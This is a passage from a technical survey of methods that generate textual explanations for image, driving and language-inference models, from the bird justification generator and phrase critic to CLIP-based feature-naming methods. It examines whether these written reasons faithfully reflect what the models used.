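| Painted bunting | A red belly | A green head with a yellow throat, a blue head |

Each label added at least one feature to the sentence, whichever bird was in the photograph. Hendricks and colleagues observed that the painted bunting label introduced colours absent from the photographs of the other two birds. They still saw some influence of the image in the oriole's sentence, because it mentioned red and yellow, which are close to the oriole's real yellow-orange.

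That argument is weak. Under the painted bunting label, the generator described the oriole as "a colorful bird with a red belly green head and a yellow throat". It wrote the same sentence for another of the three photographs, so the red and yellow probably came from the label. The details that vary within each row are better evidence that the photograph has some effect, but the generator draws its words at random, so some details could differ even for the same photograph.

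The experiment is small, and it puts the generator in a situation it was not trained for. Every training photograph came with its correct species, so the generator had no chance to learn what to do when the photograph and the label conflict. In use, they conflict whenever the CNN is wrong, which happens for about 16% of photographs. These are the cases in which a user would most need the sentence not to fit the label.

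The CNN's own mistakes tend to produce less obvious errors than the labels in the experiment. The conference version drops the experiment and shows photographs that the CNN had misclassified. In one, the CNN had labelled a Laysan albatross as a cactus wren, and the generator described a brown and white spotted bird with a long pointed beak. Hendricks and colleagues judged this description relevant to the image, and it also resembles the definition model's sentence for cactus wrens. They found that such sentences often mention features that the bird shares with the predicted species. Such a sentence can describe the photograph accurately and still make the wrong label more convincing.

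By 2018, Hendricks and colleagues had described the problem as a conflict between class relevance and image relevance. If a feature is common enough in a species, a generator can learn to mention it "without even looking at the image". They kept the generator and added a second network, the phrase critic, to check the generated sentences against the image.

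## Checking the written reason against the image

Hendricks and colleagues designed the phrase critic to catch mentions of features, such as a red eye, that are typical of a species but missing from the photograph. The generator draws its words at random, so it can produce many sentences for one photograph, and the critic picks the one that fits best.

### Choosing one of 100 sentences

For each photograph, the program works in five steps:

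1. The generator writes 100 candidate sentences.
2. A set of grammar rules extracts the attribute phrases from each sentence. These are either adjectives followed by a noun, such as "red and orange head", or a noun, verb and adjective, such as "bird is black".
3. A grounding model, which links phrases to image regions, compares each phrase with many candidate boxes in the photograph. It returns the best box and a matching score.
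4. The critic, an LSTM followed by two further layers, takes in every phrase with its box's visual features and matching score. It outputs one relevance score for the sentence.
5. The program discards sentences that the generator considers improbable and keeps the remaining one with the highest relevance score.

The grounding model learned from Visual Genome, a large collection of general photographs with labelled regions, so nobody had to draw boxes around bird parts. But its matching scores are hard to compare. A correct "yellow belly" may score much lower than a correct "yellow eye", because a belly has a less definite outline. Averaging the scores could therefore favour sentences about eyes, so the critic has to learn how to interpret each score.

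An early version of the critic appears in *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)*, by Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2017). For an image of a Brewer's blackbird, it assigned a score of 1.46 to a sentence about a black bird with a white eye and a long black beak, and −2.88 to one about a shiny blue bird with a yellow eye.

Step 5 excludes badly worded sentences that get a high relevance score. If a bird has a long neck and a red beak, "a long neck, long neck, and red beak" scores high because every phrase is true. The program therefore adds up the log-probabilities the generator gave to the words and requires a total above −5. This rule is stricter for long sentences. With natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the word probabilities must be above about 0.61 for a ten-word sentence and about 0.78 for a 20-word sentence.

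### Learning from altered descriptions

To train the critic, Hendricks and colleagues paired a true description of a photograph with a false one. If the critic gives them scores of $S_p$ and $S_n$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max(0,\; S_n - S_p + 1)$$

If the true description scores 0.9 and the false one scores 0.3, the loss is 0.4. The loss is zero when the true description scores at least 1 higher than the false one. It compares only sentences about the same photograph, which is enough for the critic to choose among 100 candidates.

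The false descriptions have to be close to the truth. The critic learns little from a description of a red cardinal paired with a photograph of a crow, because the mismatch is too obvious. But a description of another black bird might also be true of the crow. Hendricks and colleagues therefore made ten false versions for each photograph by changing a colour, size or body part in a real description. "Red head" might become "black head", and "yellow belly" might become "yellow beak". The other phrases can stay the same, so the critic has to respond to the one that is wrong.

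This training assumes that the altered phrase is false. The assumption is fairly safe for head colour, but a bird with a yellow belly may also have a yellow beak, and then the training penalises a true phrase. The altered descriptions also differ from the mistake that prompted the work, because they mostly give visible parts the wrong colour. They therefore offer little practice at rejecting a phrase such as "red eye" when a red eye is typical of the species but out of view.

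### Two thousand photographs

Hendricks and colleagues sampled 2,000 test photographs and asked online workers whether each phrase in the chosen sentence was visible. Three workers judged each phrase, and the majority decided. The comparison included sentences chosen only for their probability under the generator and sentences chosen by the average matching score:

| How the program chose the sentence | Correct phrases | Sentences with every phrase correct |
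|---|---|---|
| Probability under the generator | 76.64% | 52.10% |
| Average matching score | 76.32% | 49.85% |
| Phrase critic | 77.96% | 61.97% |

The whole-sentence figures in the text accompanying these results are slightly different, at 51.49%, 47.74% and 59.67%. The critic's gain over the first method is 9.9 or 8.2 points, depending on which figures are used, and with 2,000 photographs either gain is too large to be chance. Locating the phrases and averaging the scores did not help, so the improvement depends on the critic's training.

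The share of correct phrases rose by only 1.3 points, which is possible if the critic's mistakes fall in fewer sentences. Suppose four sentences have two phrases each and two of the eight phrases are wrong. Half the sentences are fully correct if the errors are in different sentences, but three quarters are if both errors are in the same one. Sentences with fewer phrases would also be fully correct more often. With the critic, more sentences are free of errors, but nearly two in five still contain one. The 2017 version looked better, with 85% correct phrases compared with 79%, but that test covered only 100 photographs.

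### The boxes and the red fruit

The critic also provides a box for each phrase, so a reader can see where the supposed red eye is. CUB marks bird parts with points instead of boxes, so Hendricks and colleagues measured how often the part's point fell inside the box. They also measured how far the point was from the box's centre, because a box around the whole bird would contain every point.

| How the program chose the sentence | Beak in box | Head in box | Belly in box | Eye in box | Distance to head | Distance to eye |
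|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the generator | 93.50% | 58.74% | 65.58% | 55.11% | 57.56 | 76.90 |
| Average matching score | 94.30% | 60.60% | 65.40% | 60.78% | 46.31 | 57.55 |
| Phrase critic | 95.88% | 74.06% | 66.65% | 56.72% | 20.26 | 69.83 |

The same grounding model drew all the boxes, so the differences come from which phrases the chosen sentences contain. The critic's sentences do much better on heads, but eyes remain the weakest part.

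A phrase can be wrong even when its box is well placed. For a photograph of a black-beaked bird holding a red fruit, the critic selected a sentence with "red beak". The box was in the right place, but the colour probably came from the fruit. In another case, the selected sentence correctly mentioned red feet, but the box missed them. Workers who compared explanations with and without boxes found those with boxes more informative in 41.9% of cases and no different in 49.3%.

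The critic also worked on FOIL, a collection of captions for everyday photographs in which one word may be wrong. After training on such captions, it correctly judged whether a caption was wrong 87.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best earlier method. To find the wrong word, the program left out one word at a time and chose the word whose removal raised the score most, which is occlusion applied to text. It found the right word in 73.7% of cases, compared with 39.8% for the grounding model alone. The critic was trained to find the kind of error these captions contain, so the results may not carry over to a generator's own mistakes.

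### Why a bird is not another species

Hendricks and colleagues used the critic to explain why a bird is not some similar species by looking for the lowest score instead of the highest. For a photograph of a crested auklet, the program finds the most similar photograph of another species, here a red-faced cormorant. It takes phrases from the cormorant's explanation, such as "black bird" and "long flat bill", and scores each against the auklet's photograph. "Black bird" fits the auklet too, but "long flat bill" gets the lowest score. A grammar rule then turns that phrase into the explanation that this is not a red-faced cormorant because it does not have a long flat bill.

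Such a sentence can add a detail that an ordinary explanation leaves out. The original generator's description of a blue-winged warbler as a yellow bird with a black wing and a black pointy beak also fits a common yellowthroat. The added sentence distinguishes the warbler from the yellowthroat by its lack of a black face.

*Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) tested the method by counting how often a sentence called a feature absent when people's descriptions of the photograph mentioned it. This happened for 16.26% of sentences when the program chose a phrase at random from the other species' explanations, 8.99% when a simpler network that did not locate the phrase chose it, and 7.37% when the critic chose it. The true error rates are probably higher, because a bird can have a feature that nobody mentioned.

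In a second test, they added the phrase describing the supposedly absent feature to the bird's ordinary explanation and asked the sentence classifier to name the species. Its accuracy fell from 54.38% to 36.62%, which suggests that the phrase points to a different species. But a random phrase associated with the other species lowered accuracy to 39.54%, so most of the drop didn't depend on which of that species' phrases they added.

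Hendricks and colleagues call these explanations counterfactual, which suggests that the label would change if the auklet had a long flat bill. They did not edit the bill and run the bird classifier again, because real photographs are difficult to edit in this way. They wrote that the text is not meant to reflect the network's internal reasoning. The sentence therefore justifies the label using what people say about cormorants and what the critic does not detect in the photograph.

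### The same idea for chest X-rays

Researchers have since used altered descriptions to train checkers for medical reports. In *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025) first reduce each sentence to a standard finding, such as fluid in the right lung, so that writing style does not matter. They then create about 27 million false examples by reversing a real finding, moving it to another position, or replacing it with one the patient does not have. The checker takes an X-ray and a finding, predicts whether the finding is real, and draws a box around it.

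The best version was 90% to 94% accurate on four datasets, and its boxes had an average overlap (IoU) of 0.49 to 0.57 with the correct ones. These tests used artificial errors, so Mahmood and colleagues also ran the checker on reports from seven report-writing programs. Its estimates of each program's error agreed almost perfectly with the errors calculated from the true findings, with a concordance of 0.997 out of a maximum of 1. But both errors are averages over all images in a dataset, so this result shows only that the checker can tell which program writes better reports, which is easier than catching the mistake in one patient's report.

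Neither the checker nor its forerunner, *Anatomically-Grounded Fact Checking of Automated Chest X-ray Reports* (2024), looks for findings that a report omits, so a report that leaves out a tumour could pass. The phrase critic has the same gap, since it can reject a false mention of a red eye but does not check whether the sentence omits a real one.

### Writing and pointing in one network

A network can also choose a region first and then write about it. *Multimodal Explanations* describes such a network and the two datasets of human explanations used to train it. VQA-X, the dataset for questions about images, has 41,817 explanations for 32,886 question-answer pairs. The researchers left out questions such as what colour a banana is, because people can hardly explain the answer. They included pairs of similar images, such as calm and rough water, for which the same question has different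 answers, to see whether an explanation depends on the image.

ACT-X has 18,030 photographs of people doing 397 activities, with three explanations for each photograph. Workers completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because", without naming the activity in their reason. For part of each dataset, other workers outlined the regions that best justified the answer.

The network first answers the question, using an attention map over a 14-by-14 grid of image features. A second part receives the image, the question and the answer, and computes its own attention map. It uses this map to take a weighted average of the image features and passes the result to an LSTM, which writes the reason. The only training signals are the correct answers and the words people wrote. The outlines aren't used, so the second map improves only because attending to the right place makes the words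 easier to predict. For example, a network that attends to the waves can better predict "because there are waves and foam".

Three judges compared each generated reason with a human one, for cases the network had answered correctly. The table gives the share that at least two judges rated as good as the human reason or better:

| Version | VQA-X | ACT-X |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on descriptions instead of reasons | 34.5% | 22.9% |
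| Trained on reasons, without attention | 40.1% | 21.4% |
| Trained on reasons, with attention | 45.1% | 38.2% |

The 2016 bird generator, retrained on descriptions of the ACT-X photographs, scored 17.4%. Real reasons help on VQA-X even without attention, but on ACT-X they help only when the network can also attend to a region.

The written reason still depends on the answer the network is explaining. When the network used its own predicted activities instead of the correct ones, its CIDEr score on ACT-X fell from 58.7 to 22.0. In one photograph that it wrongly labelled "vacuuming", it attended to an object resembling a vacuum cleaner and wrote a reason that matched both the object and the label.

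The second attention map agreed moderately with people's outlines, with rank correlations of 0.34 on VQA-X and 0.39 on ACT-X. The map that the network used to answer had correlations of 0.22 and 0.01. The researchers conclude that learning to write reasons improves pointing. Explanations also helped people guess whether an answer was right. On ACT-X, their accuracy was 80.5% with explanations and 51.5% without. But the correlation of 0.01 means that the region shown to the user often differs from the one that the answering part relied on most, which is partly why the map shown looks more sensible.

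### Tying the sentence to a car's controller

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, tried to make the two maps agree. They wanted introspective explanations of a network that drives a car. Their dataset, BDD-X, has 6,984 dashcam videos with over 77 hours of driving and about 26,000 actions. Workers watched each video as if they were driving instructors and wrote what the driver did and why in separate boxes. A typical pair is "The car slows down" and "because it is about to merge with the busy highway". The workers could not know the driver's reasons, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are rationalisations.

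The controller is a CNN followed by an LSTM. It computes attention weights over 240 positions in the image and predicts the car's acceleration and change of course. A second LSTM receives these predictions and writes the description and the reason. Kim and colleagues trained the controller first and then kept it fixed, so the explanations could not change how it drives. They compared three versions of the sentence writer:

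- Without alignment, the sentence writer computes its own attention map.
- With strong alignment, it uses the image features that the controller has already weighted.
- With weak alignment, it has its own map but pays a penalty for differing from the controller's.

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of weights is from another:

$$L_a = \lambda_a \sum_t \sum_i \alpha^c_{t,i} \log \frac{\alpha^c_{t,i}}{\alpha^j_{t,i}}$$

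Here $\alpha^c_{t,i}$ is the controller's weight for position $i$ at time $t$, and $\alpha^j_{t,i}$ is the sentence writer's. Suppose the controller puts 0.9 on a traffic light and 0.1 on the car ahead. Before multiplying by $\lambda_a$, the penalty is 0.37 if the sentence writer weights the two equally and 1.76 if it reverses the controller's weights.

Kim and colleagues also penalised the controller for spreading its attention widely. A moderate penalty raised its average acceleration error from 2.29 to 2.68 m/s², but made the map easier to interpret. The table compares the generated reasons with the workers' reasons by CIDEr score, and gives the share that at least two of three judges rated correct:

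| Version | CIDEr, ordinary controller | CIDEr, controller with focused attention | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 61.99 | Not reported | 64.0% |
| Strong alignment | 62.24 | 66.09 | 62.4% |
| Weak alignment | 64.19 | 69.52 | 66.0% |

With the ordinary controller, alignment improves the CIDEr score only slightly, so much of the best version's lead comes from combining alignment with focused attention. Weak alignment led no alignment by five of the 250 video intervals the judges rated, which could easily be chance. The judges rated strong alignment lowest. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller attends to places where a stop sign could be, even when there is none, and that this confuses the sentence writer. If so, the sentences became less convincing because they were based on what the controller actually attended to.

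All these scores measure how well a sentence fits the video, because nobody can write down the controller's true reasons. Alignment brings the sentence closer to what the controller attends to. In one video, the aligned versions mentioned a slow car in front, which the controller was attending to, while the unaligned version described the car as turning right. But two networks can attend to the same region and use different information from it. As with attention in text classifiers, a large weight also does not prove that the region affected the output. Kim and colleagues planned to remove regions that had no effect on the output in later work.

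### Driving models that write their reasons first

BDD-X is still used, for example in *X-Blocks* (2026), and later datasets have extended it. According to the review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), BDD-OIA took complicated scenes from BDD-X and added explanations that focus on the objects influencing the decision. The networks have changed more than the datasets, and many recent systems are vision-language-action models, large networks that take in camera images and output both text and a planned path. Some output the reasoning text before the path, so the text can in principle influence the driving.

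NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) criticises earlier collections of driving reasons for giving vague causes such as "sunny weather" and for referring to events that had not yet happened, because the labelling process used the whole clip. BDD-X's workers could also see later events, since they could move back and forth through the video. NVIDIA built a new dataset that links each driving decision to visible evidence, and rewarded the model during training when its reasoning matched its path. The paper reports that this improved consistency between the two by 37%. But they could match even if the model worked each out separately from the same images.

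In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether a driving model's written reasoning influences the path it plans. They trained models on about 50,000 real driving scenes, with reasoning written by GPT-4.1. During testing, they replaced the decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, then let the model plan the path. The planning score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. A model trained without images or reasoning scored 92.92, while one given images and reasoning but not the car's speed, past positions or route scored only 54.56. The models had mostly learned to continue the car's current motion, and the reasoning had little effect on the path.

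Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether written reasons influence the driving of Alpamayo 1.5, which *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes as a widely used open model with 10 billion weights. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration into the same scene. The planned paths were nearly identical, and the text had no measurable influence. *VLADriveBench* (2026) found a strong influence in the driving simulator CARLA. When the researchers inserted text about another car while the road was empty, the vehicle had travelled 20.1 metres less than usual after 5.9 seconds.

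CARLA's images differ from those the model was trained on, and the model sometimes wrote about speed bumps and animals that were not there. The model may rely more on the text when the images are unfamiliar. *CausalDriveBench* gives this some support, because another model, OpenREAD, responded slightly to the text once the researchers removed the images. But Alpamayo 1.5 did not respond even then, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

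Other researchers are trying to train networks so that the stated reason is connected to the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) adds a reward for faithfulness during training. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) replaces onlookers' reasons with the internal record of a rule-based planner, including the constraints and safety checks that determined its path. These reasons are true of the planner, whereas BDD-X could not guarantee that its reasons were true of the drivers. However, a network that learns to imitate both the planner's reasons and its paths may still produce a path without using the reason.

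*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) checks for this by removing the object that a model's reason depends on and regenerating both the reason and the path. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) limits the text to facts about the scene that can be checked independently, then measures how those facts change the paths of a fixed planner. The phrase critic did only the first of these checks.

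## Whether the written reason reflects what the classifier used

A reason can be true of the photograph and typical of the species, yet have very little to do with why the classifier chose its label. Suppose a classifier computes its western grebe logit by adding 4 if there is water behind the bird and 0.5 if the bird has a long pointed beak, and it outputs "western grebe" whenever the logit is above 2. For a grebe on a lake the logit is 4.5, and a generator writes that this is a western grebe because it has a long pointed beak. The phrase critic would accept the sentence, since the beak is visible. But painting out the beak lowers the logit only to 4, while replacing the lake with grass lowers it to 0.5 and changes the label. The classifier would also label a heron on the same lake a western grebe, and the generator could give the same reason.

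DARPA warned in its 2016 call for proposals that text of this kind gives a "limited (indirect at best)" account of a network's internal logic. *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization* (Guo, Anderson and colleagues, 2019) objects that the LSTM that wrote the bird sentences "only implicitly depends on the internal feature maps" of the classifier. The paper regards the LSTM as an image-captioning system that favours details that distinguish the classes.

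Hendricks and colleagues never claimed that their justifications reflect what the classifier used, and there is a good case for justifications that don't. Someone learning to identify birds wants to know what separates a grebe from an albatross, and the activation of filter 2 doesn't help. They can also check a justification by looking at the bird, as they would with a field guide, without access to the network. The case is much weaker for someone deciding whether to trust the classifier on the next photograph. If that photograph shows a grebe standing on a beach, the classifier will get it wrong even though the bird still has its beak.

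### Reasons for judgements about text

Researchers have studied the problem more closely with text, where some of the shortcuts are well known. In natural language inference, a network reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The Stanford Natural Language Inference collection (SNLI) has about 570,000 such pairs. The people who wrote its hypotheses tended to use words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" in contradictions. Like the water behind the grebe, these words often reveal the label, so a network that never sees the premise can still choose the right one 67% of the time.

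Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, added a human explanation to every pair. For the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", a worker explained that holding a stick implies using one's hands. Workers first highlighted the words they considered essential and then had to use at least half of them in the explanation. Unlike the bird descriptions, these sentences are reasons for a label. Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 of these explanations and found an error rate of 9.6% overall and 19.6% for entailment.

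They then trained an LSTM to write the explanation from the hypothesis alone. On the first 100 test pairs it scored 6.83 out of 100, with partial credit for incomplete explanations, while a network with the same encoder chose the right label for 66 pairs. A correct explanation is therefore about ten times harder to produce from giveaway words than a correct label. This makes a correct explanation some evidence that the network used the premise, but a network that outputs both a label and an explanation can still use the giveaway words for the label and the premise only for the explanation.

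The first full model allows exactly that. One LSTM reads the premise and another pass of the same encoder reads the hypothesis, which gives two lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$. The network combines them into

$$f = [\,u,\; v,\; |u-v|,\; u \odot v\,]$$

A classifier computes the label from $f$. A second LSTM then writes the explanation from $f$ and the predicted label, which it treats as the first word of its sentence. The explanation cannot affect the label because the network chooses the label first.

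The second design reverses the order. The network first writes an explanation, and a separate classifier then chooses the label from that explanation without seeing the premise or the hypothesis. This is possible because people's explanations usually make the label obvious. Given only a human explanation, the classifier was 96.83% accurate.

| Design | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
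| Label only | 84.01% | None written |
| Label first, then explanation | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explanation first, then label | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explanation first, with attention to the input words | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Camburu and colleagues graded explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand. For the label-first design, they counted only the 80 pairs the model labeled correctly. They had also tuned that model for label accuracy rather than explanation quality, which puts it at a slight disadvantage in the comparison. Even so, the model labels 84% of pairs correctly but produces a correct explanation for about a third of those, so it must often reach its labels without using the correct reason.

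An automatic score would not have shown this. On BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with human explanations, the label-first model scored 22.40, nearly the same as the 22.51 for one person's explanation compared with two others'. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) also calls the automatic evaluation unreliable and notes that papers compare 50 to 100 explanations by hand instead. Neither method measures faithfulness, since both assess only whether the explanation is right about the two sentences.

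Camburu and colleagues argue that when the explanation-first model predicts a correct label, we can be more confident that it did so for the right reasons. The text does determine the label in this design, unlike in the bird generator. But the label classifier may respond more to the form of the text than to its content. Workers often wrote "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" for contradictions, "X implies Y" for entailment and "Just because X, doesn't mean Y" for neutral pairs. A network could take the word "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction, begin its explanation with "One cannot", and fill in the rest afterwards. The label would then follow from the explanation, but the explanation would omit the network's actual basis for choosing contradiction.

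### Searching for contradictions

If a network's reasons describe stable knowledge, they should at least agree with each other. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, looked for pairs that do not. They examined the explanation-first model with attention, using this procedure:

1. Take the model's explanation for a test pair and turn it into statements that contradict it, by deleting "not" or by moving its content into another label's template. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
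2. Give each contradictory statement, with the original premise, to a second network trained to work backwards from an explanation to a hypothesis.
3. Run the original model on the premise and the new hypothesis.
4. Count a contradiction if the model's new explanation matches one of the contradictory statements word for word.

One premise described a man snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model predicted entailment and explained that snowboarding is done outside. For "The guy is outside", it predicted contradiction and explained that snowboarding is not done outside.

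The search started from 9,824 test pairs and found 1,044 contradictions, or 540 without duplicates. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of these and judged that 82% used a realistic hypothesis, which gives an estimate of about 443, or 4.5% of the number of test pairs. The true number could be higher because step 4 misses any contradiction worded slightly differently. But the researchers found none in three attempts to find them without the backward network, so a user might rarely come across one.

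A contradiction between two explanations does not prove that either is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a network that answers questions about a photograph of a dog. The network might detect the dog when processing one question and miss it when processing another. "There is a dog" and "there is no dog" would then both accurately describe what the network detected, and the error would be in its image recognition.

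In the snowboarding case, the written reason probably reflects what the model used. The model computes the label from the explanation, so the claim that snowboarding is not done outside probably led to the wrong label. Checking for contradictions can also miss unfaithful explanations. A generator that mentions the pointed beak for every grebe never contradicts itself, even if the classifier doesn't use the beak.

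### Whether the label and the reason depend on the same input

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith proposed a more direct check in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2021). They trained T5, a transformer that turns one text into another, to output a label and a reason together for e-SNLI and for multiple-choice commonsense questions, so their results are not about recurrent networks.

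The first test adds noise to the input and checks whether the labels and the reasons get worse at similar noise levels. If the labels became much less accurate while the reasons stayed good, the network would probably be producing the two separately. The second test uses gradients to find the input words that matter most for the label, then checks whether the same words matter for the reason. The T5 models showed the expected association between labels and reasons in both tests.

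The imaginary grebe classifier would fail this kind of test, because replacing the lake changes the label but not the beak, which is the evidence for the sentence. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Wiegreffe and colleagues treat the association as necessary for faithfulness but not proof of it. For example, the word "sleeping" could affect both outputs, as a cue that reveals the label and as part of a sensible argument in the reason.

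### Reading a classifier's features instead of training a writer

All these networks learned to give reasons from human examples. Another group of methods takes a finished image classifier and looks for words that match its features, so nobody has to supply any reasons. Guo and colleagues did this early on for CUB. They estimated how strongly each filter in the last convolutional layer goes with each attribute, such as "red eye", from the photographs that activate the filter and the attributes people mentioned for those photographs. Rare attributes count for more. The score of attribute $t$ for photograph $x$ and class $c$ is then

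$$p(t \mid x, c) = \sum_k p(t \mid f_k)\; p(f_k \mid x, c)$$

The second factor is the importance of filter $f_k$, which depends on its average response multiplied by its weight for the class, as in class activation mapping. Suppose one filter has an importance of 0.7 and is associated with "red eye" at 0.5 and "black crown" at 0.3, while another has an importance of 0.3 and is associated with them at 0.1 and 0.6. "Red eye" then scores 0.38 and "black crown" 0.39. The program puts the top five attributes into a template sentence with the word "because". For one photograph, the sentence listed the bird's red eye, white throat, long neck, and black head and crown as the reasons for the label "eared grebe".

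This method's sentence depends on the classifier's own weights, which the bird generator never received. But when a photograph activates a filter, the method counts every attribute of that photograph equally, regardless of where in the photograph the filter responded. The attributes also came from captions whose writers had been told to leave out the background, so the method has no word for a lake. If a filter detects water, the photographs that activate it will show water birds, and the method will name the filter after the birds' eyes and necks.

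Later methods use CLIP to compare features with phrases, which provides a much larger vocabulary. In 2023 Moayeri and colleagues introduced Text-To-Concept, which starts from the list of features $z$ that a classifier passes to its final layer. It fits a linear map, called an aligner, that turns $z$ into CLIP's own vector for the same image:

$$\min_{W,b}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \lVert W z(x) + b - E_{\text{img}}(x) \rVert^2$$

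This needs images but no labels, and it doesn't change the classifier. The program then ranks phrases by the cosine similarity between $Wz + b$ and CLIP's vector for each phrase, which measures how closely the two vectors align.

An example with two features shows how Text-To-Concept can pick a feature that contributes less to the logit than another. Suppose a photograph of a grebe has a value of 3 for water and 4 for the beak, and the western grebe logit is $2 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 4 = 8$. Suppose also that the aligner leaves these values unchanged and CLIP represents "open water" as $(1, 0)$ and "pointed beak" as $(0, 1)$. The similarities, which don't use the weights 2 and 0.5, are 0.6 and 0.8, so Text-To-Concept picks the beak even though water contributes 6 of the logit's 8 units. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto,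 2025) shows a real case in which Text-To-Concept's explanation for the label "cat" was "cushions".

The paper's own method, TEXTER, first tries to isolate the important features. It applies Integrated Gradients to the features, with all zeros as the reference, and keeps the six that contribute most to the logit. In the toy example the contributions are 6 and 2, so water comes first. TEXTER then synthesises an image that strongly activates the chosen features, passes this "concept image" through the classifier and the aligner, and looks for the closest phrases. For the cat it found "whisker spots".

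Yamauchi and colleagues checked whether the concept images preserve the original prediction. The images did so in 92% of cases for ResNet-50 but only 11% for a vision transformer. Separating the features first with a sparse autoencoder raised the vision transformer's figure to 99% and lowered ResNet-50's to 83%. A preserved prediction shows that the picture contains enough evidence for the label, but not that the phrase describes that evidence. A synthesised picture can include other things, such as the arm in the picture of a dumbbell, and CLIP may match the phrase to those.

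### Different words for the same heatmap

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextCAM*, add phrases that describe the evidence behind a heatmap. Their method first gives each feature map a direction in CLIP's space. It collects the images that activate the feature map most and least, and calculates the direction $p_j$ that best separates the two groups. It then combines these directions, using the weights $w_j^c$ from Grad-CAM or a similar method and each feature map's average response $a_j$:

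$$T_c(x) = \sum_j w_j^c\, a_j\, p_j$$

A large term in this sum requires the feature map to be active and to count towards the class. The last step looks for a few phrases whose CLIP vectors add up to something close to $T_c$. With these vectors as the columns of $E$, it minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert T_c - E\omega \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert \omega \rVert_1 + \beta\, \omega^{T} G\, \omega, \qquad \omega \ge 0$$

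Each entry of $\omega$ is the weight of one phrase. The second term keeps the number of phrases small, and the third discourages pairs with nearly the same meaning.

TextCAM did well on a small test where the right answer was known. Zhao and colleagues generated pictures of red and blue cubes and balls in equal numbers, then trained two classifiers on the same frozen CNN features, one for shape and one for colour. The two classifiers' heatmaps were nearly identical and covered the object. For a red ball, the right word is "ball" for the shape classifier and "red" for the colour classifier. TextCAM's top word was correct for all 100 test pictures with each classifier, even when the pictures also contained yellow cylinders. A caption of the picture could not do this, because it would be the same for both classifiers. However, the test was easy, with only six words to choose from and no background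 that either classifier could use.

Two further experiments are less convincing. In one, TextCAM mostly gave words for shapes to ResNet-50s trained on sketches, and gave more colour words to one trained on clip art. A method that described the pictures and ignored the classifier would do the same, since sketches have little colour. The other experiment used a shape classifier trained on pictures in which 90% of cubes were blue, 90% of balls red and 90% of cylinders yellow. Switching off 175 of its 2,048 features raised its accuracy on pictures with balanced colours from 75.7% to 84.3%. Zhao and colleagues present this as debiasing guided by TextCAM, but they chose the 175 features using a separate classifier trained on colour labels, not TextCAM's phrases. They do report that TextCAM's most common words shifted from colours to shapes afterwards, as they should if the words follow what the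 classifier uses.

### Ranking phrases by their effect on the logit

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, argue that similarity to an image cannot establish faithfulness, because a phrase can match what is visible without affecting the label. They also reject covering up the region a phrase refers to, since "snake body" and "scaly texture" would require covering the same pixels. Their new method, FaithTrace, changes the classifier's features instead:

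1. It aligns the features with CLIP through the same kind of linear map as Text-To-Concept.
2. For each candidate phrase $t$, it calculates the change in the features that would most quickly increase their similarity $s$ to the phrase. With $\hat{t}$ for the phrase's CLIP vector and $\hat{h}$ for the aligned features, both scaled to length 1, this direction is

$$v_t \propto W^{T}\big(\hat{t} - s\,\hat{h}\big)$$

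3. It scales the direction to length 1, giving $\hat{v}_t$, and calculates how a small step $\epsilon$ along it would change the logit $g_c$ of the predicted class. As in TCAV, this is a directional derivative:

$$g_c(z + \epsilon \hat{v}_t) - g_c(z) \approx \epsilon\, \nabla g_c(z) \cdot \hat{v}_t$$

4. It ranks the phrases by $\nabla g_c(z) \cdot \hat{v}_t$, the directional score, and outputs those at the top.

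The candidate phrases come from two other models. GPT-3.5-turbo is given only the name of the predicted class and supplies 100 short phrases. Qwen2.5-VL is also given the photograph and supplies 30. The prompts ask for features of the background as well as the object, so the list can include "open water".

In the toy example, the direction for "open water" is $(0.8, -0.6)$ and its score is $2 \times 0.8 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 1.3$. The direction for "pointed beak" is the opposite, so its score is −1.3. FaithTrace therefore picks "open water", whereas Text-To-Concept picked "pointed beak".

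But the negative score is misleading, because the beak adds 2 to the logit. The score is negative because cosine similarity depends only on the mix of features, so increasing the similarity to the beak means reducing the share of water, which matters more to the classifier. Having only two features exaggerates the effect, but the formula also subtracts part of the existing features in a real network, which may be one reason most phrases have negative scores there.

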